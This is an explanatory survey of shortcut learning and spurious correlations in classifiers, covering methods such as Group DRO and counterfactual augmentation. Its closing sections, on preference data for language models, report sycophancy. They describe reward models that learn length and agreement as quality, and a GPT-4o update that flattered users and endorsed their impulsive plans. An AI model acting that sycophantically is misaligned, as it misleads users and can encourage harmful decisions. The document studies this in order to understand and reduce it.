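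Design can't remove every link. Doctors can't randomly decide which patients are too ill to travel to the radiology department, and some links exist in the world itself. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,507 images of follicles from rat ovaries, which a classifier has to sort into "primordial" and "growing". Growing follicles have additional layers of cells, but they are also usually larger, and size alone gives the right label for 82% of the images. Changing the scanning schedule wouldn't remove this link, so the developer has to find or create more images of small growing follicles and large primordial ones.

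### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is a copy of a training example with one minimal change. The label stays the same if the change affects only the shared feature, and changes if it affects the core feature. In the running example, a developer could move each of the 1,000 birds to the other background, or replace each bird with one of the other type and keep the background. Either way, the 950 majority pictures produce 950 exceptions and the 50 exceptions produce 50 majority pictures, so the background matches the label in exactly half of the 2,000 originals and copies.

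For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had crowd workers revise film reviews and sentence pairs so that a different label became correct, changing no more than necessary. If horror films tend to get bad reviews, for example, a classifier may learn to treat "horror" as a negative word. A worker who turns a bad review of a horror film into a good one leaves that word in place, so it then appears with both labels. Classifiers trained only on the original texts did badly on the revised ones, and vice versa, but classifiers trained on both did well on both.

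People take a long time to edit examples by hand, and they change only what occurs to them. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites evidence that such data can be ineffective or even harmful. For instance, if most workers reverse a review by inserting "not", a model may learn to rely on "not" and neglect other ways of expressing an opinion.

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Bender, Delzer and colleagues automate the edits in a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which uses the classifier's own weaknesses to decide what to change:

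1. An image generator alters each training picture slightly until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, which can be a person or a program, compares the two pictures and judges whether the core feature has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the altered picture goes into the training set with its original label. If it has, the picture gets the new label or is left out.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats.

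For example, a classifier meant to recognise blond hair may learn to associate it with women. To change the classifier's answer from "blond" to "not blond", the generator may give a blond woman a man's face and leave her hair unchanged. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the training set gains a blond man, the combination it lacked, without anyone having to name the shared feature in advance.

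The researchers tested the method on five datasets. In the first four, they used 1,000 examples and a strong artificial correlation. The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups.

| Task and shared feature | Ordinary training | Best other method | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
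| Blond hair, sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Growing follicle, size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The method did best on four of the five, although the competing methods received perfect group labels. But in most experiments, its teacher was another network trained on additional data without the artificial correlation, and a developer with a real problem would rarely have such data. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but Bender, Delzer and colleagues tested this only on the simple squares and with a weaker correlation. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the benefit came from the teacher's judgements, not from the additional pictures.

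The generator is just as important. With three other generators, accuracy on the cancer task was between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than before. With a good generator, the method worked even when the training data contained none of the exceptions that balancing requires.

Other methods need no teacher. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) cover the parts of a picture whose removal moves the model's answer towards another class, then train on the altered picture with its original label. This forces the model to use other evidence, such as a swan's wings when its head is hidden. With one pretrained model, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on ImageNet and by 18.0 points on artistic renditions of the same categories. The program could cover a whole bird and leave a picture of water labelled "waterbird", so the researchers filter out changes that seem to destroy a picture's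 meaning.

A generator can also create missing combinations from scratch. *SAGE* (2026) retrains a network's last layer on either generated pictures or an equal number of real ones, balanced by discarding examples. Worst-group accuracy was higher with the generated pictures on both Waterbirds (85.9% against 80.8%) and CelebA (79.5% against 69.0%).

### New shortcuts from the edits

Editing can leave traces, such as unnatural edges around a pasted bird. Suppose that the developer makes the 900 missing exceptions by editing copies of majority pictures. The training set then has 950 majority pictures and 50 natural exceptions without traces, and 900 edited exceptions with them. A model could learn to follow the background when it detects no trace, and to give the opposite answer when it detects one. This rule gets 1,850 of the 1,900 pictures right, or 97.4%, but it fails on every natural exception.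 To prevent this, the developer can also paste birds onto new backgrounds of their usual kind, so that traces are equally common in all groups.

Edits can also change the core feature by mistake. If a program replaces a duck with a sparrow and keeps the label "waterbird", the bird becomes a less reliable guide to the label. Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with two shared features, the background and a watermark that matched the label in 90% of the training pictures. When edits made only the background uninformative, worst-group accuracy was 93.4%. Swapping the bird in 5% of the edited pictures without changing the label reduced it to 63.4%.

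In Alavi's simplified theory, a perfectly reliable core feature becomes less reliable than the watermark once more than 10% of the edits are bad. The trained networks tolerated fewer bad edits than this, partly because there were far fewer waterbirds than landbirds. When the edits covered both shared features, a model could tolerate more bad edits because it had no shortcut left to use.

Generated edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check changed the background. They raised worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds from 74.1% to 80.0%, while exact edits gave 94.0%.

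### Labelling where models disagree

A developer with many unlabelled pictures can spend the labelling budget on those that distinguish between possible rules. Suppose two models fit the training data well, but one relies on the bird and the other on the background. They give different answers only for exceptions, so the developer can run both on 18,000 unlabelled pictures and pay annotators to label only the roughly 900 on which the models disagree.

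Deciding which model is better takes far fewer labels. If an annotator is right 90% of the time, each label favours the correct model by nine to one. Three independent labels that all support the same model favour it by 9³, or 729 to one.

It is hard to train two models that rely on different features. Two copies trained in the ordinary way may both use the background, in which case they will also agree on the exceptions. During training, the developer can penalise the second model for agreeing with the first on unlabelled pictures, but the two models may then disagree about something irrelevant, so annotators still have to decide the correct answers.

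Ordinary copies can still help find shared features. Alavi's program collected pictures on which two copies disagreed or one had low confidence, and used language models to suggest what these pictures had in common. In all nine runs with exact edits, it confirmed the same shared features as when it started from labelled mistakes. However, Alavi did not use the disagreements to choose pictures for labelling.

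### The Whac-A-Mole problem

The main objection to these corrections is that removing one shortcut can make another worse. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a model has to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture also has a city or country background and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other.

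The table shows accuracy before and after balancing by discarding, calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report.

| Groups balanced by | Similar data | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

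Balancing by background solved the problem with unusual backgrounds, but accuracy on unusual objects fell by 30 points. Balancing by both features avoided this drop but kept only 1% of the data, because every group had to be cut to the size of the smallest, and only 0.25% of the pictures have both an unusual background and an unusual object. In general, if k independent features each match the label 95% of the time, balancing by all of them keeps 0.1^k of the data, or one picture in a thousand for three features.

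Alavi's theory explains the effect as a loss of accidental support. In a simple linear model, each feature adds or subtracts evidence according to how reliable it is in training, measured as log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for a feature that is right in a share ρ of cases. Suppose that the car's shape is right 90% of the time, which gives 2.20, and that the background and the object are each right 95% of the time, which gives 2.94. For a clearly visible car with an unusual object, the evidence is

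- before balancing: 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20, so the answer is right
- after balancing the background: 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, so the answer is wrong

The model gives the object the same weight as before, but the background no longer cancels it out. If both features are unusual, the evidence rises from −3.68 to −0.74. Alavi proves that, in this model, making another feature uninformative never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other groups.

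The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since accuracy on cars where both features were unusual rose in every case. Alavi's results on Waterbirds with watermarks fit it too. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy on pictures with only an unusual watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Correcting for both raised it to 98.2%. The objection therefore applies more to correcting one feature and testing only that one than to correcting features at all.

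The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and that adding a similar watermark to other pictures makes models more likely to label them "carton". Training on pictures with altered textures increased one measure of this reliance from 30 to 36 points, but that is a difference of only three pictures, because the measure uses the 50 carton pictures in the validation set. *MiMu* (2025) also reports that networks trained with both a background and a watermark shortcut often performed between networks trained with only one of them, which suggests that shortcuts can partly replace each other.

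Li and colleagues propose training a separate last layer for each type of edit and combining the layers' predictions according to the picture. On UrbanCars, this method was 90.8% accurate when both features were unusual and 96.7% accurate on data similar to the training set. However, the developer has to know which features to edit.

Correcting for some shared features does not reduce a model's reliance on the others. In another experiment, Alavi added eight artificial shared features to pictures of cats and dogs and corrected for four of them. Accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Such features are also hard to detect one at a time, because changing one rarely changes the model's answer while the other seven support it. In three of five runs, a test that counted changed answers found none of the eight, whereas a test that measured changes in the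 model's scores found them all.

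## Reducing the reliance by changing the training

A developer can leave the examples as they are and change how the model learns from them. The usual remedies for overfitting do this, but on their own they do little against a feature that predicts the label in the training data. Researchers have designed methods that give more influence to the examples in which the shared feature doesn't match the label, or that make it harder for the model to rely on that feature.

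### The usual remedies for overfitting

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights, and early stopping ends training before the model has fitted every example. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so the network can't depend on just a few of them. An ensemble averages the scores of several separately trained models.

These remedies make memorising harder or less harmful. To memorise a single photograph, a network has to put large weights on details that occur nowhere else, and this usually happens late in training. But a shared feature needs only a moderate weight to lower the loss on hundreds of examples. The network learns it early, many units can respond to it, and separately trained copies of the network are likely to learn it too.

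An ensemble can even do worse on the exceptions than a single model. After 50 training steps, the two-weight model had a margin of 3.0 on the majority and −1.8 on the exceptions. Suppose each copy of the model has memorised different details, which add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to its scores. A single copy then gets 93% of new majority examples right and 18% of new exceptions. Averaging five copies reduces the standard deviation to 2/√5, or about 0.9. The ensemble gets nearly all majority examples right but only 2% of the exceptions. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, so the developer sees only an improvement.

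Sagawa and colleagues tried two of the remedies on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They either used a weight penalty 10,000 times the usual one or stopped training after a single pass through the data. The table compares ordinary training with Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.

| Settings | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
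|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The strong penalty reduced memorising. With the usual settings, the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy was 100% in training and 60.0% in the test. With the strong penalty, it was 35.7% in training and 21.3% in the test. The gap shrank because the network no longer fitted the rare examples. When a network can't fit everything, its average loss is lowest if it fits a small group poorly. Dropout didn't solve the problem either. The BERT models for MultiNLI used it throughout, and still scored 82.5% on average but 65.7% in their worst group.

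### Group DRO

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

max over groups g of L_g(w)

where L_g is the average loss over the examples in group g. If future data contain the same groups in other proportions, their average loss can't exceed that of the worst group.

Jumping to the worst group at every step can make training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm shifts its attention gradually. Every group has a share q_g, and the shares add up to 1. One step goes as follows:

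1. Draw an example from some group g and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(ηℓ), then divide all the shares by their sum.
3. Change the model's weights by −α × q_g × (gradient of ℓ).

The numbers η and α set the step sizes. Suppose the two-weight model uses only the shared feature, with a weight of 2.94. Its loss is 0.05 on a majority example and 2.99 on an exception. If the majority and the exceptions start with equal shares and η is 0.1, one update of the shares raises the exceptions' share from 50% to 57%. Ten updates would raise it to 95% if the losses stayed the same. But as the model improves on the exceptions, their loss falls and their share stops growing.

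Fixed group weights can't always match Group DRO, because some groups are harder to learn than others. On MultiNLI, sampling every group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for Group DRO. Equal sampling seemed to put too much weight on the rare group at the expense of the others. Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed weighting leads to the same solution as Group DRO when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). They also gave a counterexample for non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks.

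Group DRO needs strong regularisation, meaning a large weight penalty or early stopping. If a network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so there is no worst group to improve. On CelebA with the usual settings, Group DRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. A strong weight penalty raised Group DRO to 86.7% and lowered ordinary training to 37.8%.

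Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss. A further correction therefore adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is an adjustable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. On Waterbirds, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

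Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, although the labels can be imperfect. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced the label for a person's sex with one for whether they wore lipstick, and added labels for four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. This produced 64 groups, but the method still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups.

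Group DRO also assumes that the training examples in a group are typical of that group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, broke this assumption by training on blond men without glasses and testing on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data. Their version lets each example's internal representation move a small distance in the direction that raises its loss, with larger distances for smaller groups. It reached 72.1%.

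### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, dispensed with group labels for the training data. They first train a model in the ordinary way for a limited time and collect the training examples it gets wrong, the error set E. They then train a second model to minimise

λ × (sum of losses in E) + (sum of losses outside E)

where λ is greater than 1. The method assumes that the first model learns the shared feature before the core one, so that its mistakes are mostly exceptions. In the two-weight example this works perfectly. After 50 steps the model gets exactly the 50 exceptions wrong, and λ = 19 gives them the same total weight as the 950 others. If the first model trains for too long, the error set is empty.

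Mislabelled majority pictures also end up in the error set, and with λ = 19 the second model would train on each of them 19 times.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. More than half of the set was waterbirds on water, which follow the pattern. These were useful because waterbirds of any kind are fairly rare in the data. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the set with another from the same group hardly changed the results, so the method depends on the mix of groups rather than the particular pictures.

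Keeping the error set fixed was important too. A related method minimises the average loss over the share of examples that currently has the highest loss, so its selection changes throughout training. It reached only 75.9%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. When Liu and colleagues recomputed their error set every ten passes through the data, their result fell to 77.1%.

The advantage over ordinary training is less certain than these figures suggest. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, the two were practically level on Waterbirds.

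### Deep Feature Reweighting

A network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers have extracted. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that ordinary training already extracts core features along with shared ones, so it may be enough to change how the last layer weighs them. The method, Deep Feature Reweighting, first trains the whole network on all the data. It then freezes everything except the last layer and fits a new one on a small set with equal groups, by minimising

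(1/m) × [log(1 + e^(−y₁ s₁)) + … + log(1 + e^(−yₘ sₘ))], with s = v·h(x) + b

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that reaches the last layer, v and b are the new weights, and y is +1 or −1. Developers usually add a weight penalty.

In the running example, the developer could take 25 pictures from each of the four groups. A network trained only on those 100 pictures would miss what it could learn about birds from the other 900. Deep Feature Reweighting learns the features from all 1,000 pictures and uses the balanced 100 only to decide how much each feature counts. It needs group labels only for enough examples to build the balanced set.

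Jo and colleagues report the following results on Waterbirds. All four methods used group labels in the validation set to choose settings.

| Method | Group labels for training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 97.3% | 62.6% |
| Just Train Twice | none | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | for the balanced set | 97.0% | 90.2% |
| Group DRO | for every example | 92.7% | 90.6% |

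Deep Feature Reweighting nearly matched Group DRO on the worst group and had a much higher average. On CelebA, however, it scored 80.7% against Group DRO's 89.3%.

Some of the remaining error on Waterbirds comes from incorrect labels. Three landbird species in the dataset are labelled "waterbird", and correcting those labels raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 94.1%.

A new last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers have lost, so *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) gives it features from all layers. When a penalty made this last layer use fewer features, the layer kept few from early layers and many from deep ones.

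### Invariant risk minimisation

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation in 2019. It uses data from several environments, such as hospitals or cameras, and looks for a rule that is equally suitable in all of them. Training minimises the sum, over environments e, of

L_e(f) + λ × D_e²

where L_e is the average loss in environment e, and D_e is the rate at which that loss would change if somebody multiplied all the model's scores by a number slightly above 1. D_e is zero when no such rescaling would help, so the penalty punishes a model that is too confident in one place and not confident enough in another.

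Suppose that two parks supply equally many bird pictures. The background matches the label in 95% of pictures from one park and 85% from the other, while blur makes the core feature right in 90% of pictures from both. Over all the pictures, each feature is right 90% of the time, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer either. Its best score for a single feature is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. For a model that uses only the background,

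- first park: D = 2.20 × (0.90 − 0.95) = −0.11
- second park: D = 2.20 × (0.90 − 0.85) = 0.11

The squares add up to 0.024. Both values of D are zero for a model that uses only the bird, so a large λ pushes training towards that model.

The method requires a label for each example's environment, but no group labels. It assumes that the core feature relates to the label in the same way in every environment, while the shared features' relation to it varies. With few environments, that variation may not be enough for the method to exclude the shared features. Suppose the pictures also have a watermark that matches the label in 85% of pictures from the first park and 95% from the second, independently of the background. A model that adds the two features gets a signal with exactly the same relation to the label in both parks. The penalty is therefore zero, and the model will learn to use the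 signal because it helps predict the label. In a third park where both patterns are reversed, the signal points to the wrong label.

Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved in 2020 that this problem is general. For linear models and a particular kind of data, invariant risk minimisation can fail unless there are more environments than independent shared features. A developer who hasn't noticed the shared features can't know how many environments are needed. For nonlinear models, they proved that a model can incur almost no penalty in the training environments and still behave like an ordinarily trained one in environments that differ enough from them.

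### Generative classifiers

Most classifiers estimate p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier estimates p(x | y), the probability of the input given each label, and chooses the label for which p(x | y) × p(y) is largest. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they repeatedly add random noise, have a diffusion model predict that noise under each label, and choose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they put each label in front of the text and add up the log probabilities of all its words.

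An ordinary classifier that relies on the background to identify birds stops learning from the majority of examples, where the background matches the bird. A generative classifier keeps learning from them because it also has to model the bird's pixels. On CivilComments, the gradient from majority examples soon vanished in an ordinary classifier, but in a generative one it stayed about as large as the gradient from minority examples.

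A classifier that learns both features can still rely on one much more than the other. In Li, Kumar and Pathak's toy data, the core feature equals the label plus noise with standard deviation σ, and the shared feature matches the label 90% of the time. They used linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that models each class as a bell curve. With unlimited data, the core feature contributes 2/σ² to the classifier's score for a typical example, and the shared feature contributes 4.4. When σ is 0.15, the core feature contributes 89, and the shared feature is irrelevant. When σ is 0.6, the core feature contributes 5.6, and the classifier gets about 37% of the examples where the shared feature doesn't match the label wrong. In the experiments, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression at this noise level, even on data like the training set.

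They compared their classifiers against ordinary training and three correction methods on five datasets. The figures are accuracies in the worst group or, for Camelyon, at a new hospital.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best correction method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue with cancer) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
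| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The large gain on Waterbirds was measured against a low baseline. All the networks started from random weights, so ordinary training scored only 32.2%, compared with 60% or more for pretrained networks. None of the methods used group labels, so Deep Feature Reweighting balanced only the ordinary labels in this test. Pretrained networks with group labels reach about 90% on Waterbirds, well above the generative classifier. On CivilComments, the generative classifier also reduced accuracy on ordinary held-out comments from 90.6% to 79.8%.

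Model size doesn't explain the gains. On CivilComments, a network of the same design and size scored 35.7% on its worst group when it predicted the label from the text. Also training it to predict the text without the label made no difference. The main obstacle is the computation required, since the classifier has to run at least once for every possible label, and many times per label with a diffusion model. Li, Kumar and Pathak say this takes too much computation to be practical at present.

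### How the methods compare

Ordinary training performs better against new methods than many papers on those methods suggest. In a 2020 benchmark, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the special methods, including invariant risk minimisation and Group DRO. Their datasets mostly tested how models handle new sources or styles, such as drawings after training on photographs, rather than reliance on a single known shared feature. Waterbirds does test reliance on such a feature, and published worst-group accuracies there for pretrained networks with ordinary training range from 60.0% to 85.5%. Part of a new method's apparent gain can therefore come from comparing it with poorly tuned ordinary training.

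Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods when data are scarce. They used the five image tasks on which Bender had earlier tested Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds edited pictures approved by a teacher. Four of the tasks had two versions, one with a single minority group and one with two. In each version the developer had 1,000 pictures, with 8 from each minority group in the training set and 2 in the validation set. The fifth task used a follicle dataset, which was larger and kept its natural proportions.

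Two of the methods need some explanation. Both start from the direction v in a layer's activity that corresponds to the shared feature. For binary features it can be the average activity of, say, waterbirds on water minus that of waterbirds on land. P-ClArC removes this direction by replacing the activity a with

a′ = a − [v·(a − z)] v

where v has length 1 and z is the average activity of examples without the feature. RR-ClArC leaves the activity alone, but adds a penalty that grows with the square of how strongly the model's output changes along v.

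The researchers used either the true group labels or labels they derived with SpRAy, the program that sorts heatmaps. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions. The averages in the table are calculated from Delzer and Bender's results. "Group average" is the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

| Method | Worst group, nine versions, true labels | Group average, nine versions, true labels | Group average, five versions, true labels | Group average, five versions, SpRAy labels |
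|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.3% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 35.8% | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 48.4% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 47.9% | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 60.5% | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 63.4% | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation had the best group average in six of the nine versions, and SpRAy's mistakes didn't affect it because it uses no group labels. However, it is Bender's own method, and its teacher again had balanced data that the other methods lacked. In one version of the tissue task it brought no improvement, and the researchers could not find out why.

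The setup also disadvantaged the two older methods. To treat all methods alike, Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, rather than training with it from the start. Deep Feature Reweighting works best with balanced examples that the network hasn't seen, but here it had to reuse 32 training pictures. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On the follicles, where the balanced set had 372 pictures, the method raised the group average from 72.5% to 82.7%, just below the best result of 83.9%. The ranking therefore applies to very small minorities and is weak evidence about datasets with hundreds of exceptions.

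SpRAy did well when the shared feature was simple, such as a bright background, but poorly otherwise. In the smile-recognition task, only 20% of the 30 pictures it assigned to one minority group belonged there. In the hair-colour task, it sorted people by background colour instead of by sex. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers had to draw the boundaries by hand, and they already knew which feature they were looking for.

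### Choosing the settings

Developers normally choose each method's settings, such as the strength of the weight penalty or the number of training steps, by average accuracy on the validation set. This tends to favour models that rely on the shortcut. In Liu and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, average accuracy was 93.5% for Group DRO and 97.3% for ordinary training, so a developer comparing averages would reject the model that does far better on the exceptions. When the researchers chose the settings of Just Train Twice by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

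A fairly small validation set with group labels may be enough. Just Train Twice did equally well when Liu and colleagues chose its settings with only 119 validation pictures, but fell to 76.0% with about 60. However, half of the birds of each kind in the Waterbirds validation set were deliberately placed on the unusual background. About 13 of the 119 pictures would therefore have shown a waterbird on land, compared with one or two in a random sample with the same proportions as the training data.

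With only two validation examples in each of two minority groups, luck can decide which model a developer chooses. A model that gets half of all exceptions right has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 72%. A model that gets 90% of exceptions right has only a 66% chance of getting all four right.

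Delzer and Bender saw this with P-ClArC on one version of the hair-colour task, where removing the direction after the first layer scored best on the validation set, but removing it after the sixth scored best on the test set. For RR-ClArC on the follicles with SpRAy's labels, validation scores were almost useless for predicting test scores. Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting suffered less because they had fewer settings to try, so there were fewer chances for a bad model to score well in validation. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation avoids group labels at this stage too. It decides when to stop training by how often the teacher agrees that an edit that changed the model's answer also changed the correct answer, so the choice depends on how good the teacher and the edits are.

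## Shared features in preference data for language models

A question to a chatbot can have many good answers, so developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train the language model on their choices. The label records which answer people preferred but not why. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, more neatly laid out, more confident or more agreeable, the model can learn these features as if they were quality.

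### Reward models and DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. A standard formula converts two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

This is the logistic loss of the two-weight model, with the difference between two scores as the margin. The language model then writes its own answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point.

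Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It applies the same loss to the language model itself, using as the score of an answer

β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

A weak preference in the data can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose annotators choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 52.5% of the time, so the reward model scores agreeable answers 0.1 higher. In theory, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). With β = 0.05, the odds of an agreeable answer rise by a factor of e², or 7.4. A model that agreed half the time would then agree 88% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum.

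### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained models with 7 billion weights on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contained human comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack contained technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contained dialogues with automatically generated better and worse replies. The researchers grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

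| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The resulting models did about as well as those trained with a learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour long answers. However, when the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, the chosen answers won only 48% of the time, even though they were longer than those of the length-trained model. Training for length must therefore have changed the answers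 in other ways.

Singhal and colleagues also balanced the comparisons so that preferred answers were not longer on average than rejected ones. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting which answer people preferred also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Length is harder to classify as spurious than a watery background, because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

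### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. They used logistic regression to predict which answer people preferred, based on named features of the answers. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out comparisons, roughly as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. All else being equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this feature was consistently among the most predictive.

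Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, though. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The figures below give the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

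| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was modest overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the simple explanation that annotators reward flattery. The results are still consistent with Sharma and colleagues' result, because HH-RLHF had the largest overall gap of the three. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, shows that the problem can be serious in parts of a dataset.

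Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, annotators may be correct to prefer responses that agree, yet a model may still learn to associate agreement with reward in general. Agreement is then a shared feature of the preferred responses, even though no label is wrong.

Preference comparisons are only one source of sycophancy. When researchers placed a user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, without further training.

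### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, it explained that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI noted can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

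The model had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The trial had much the same weakness as a held-out test, because people who like agreeable answers would reward the same feature in the trial as in the ratings. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

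### Why more comparisons may not help

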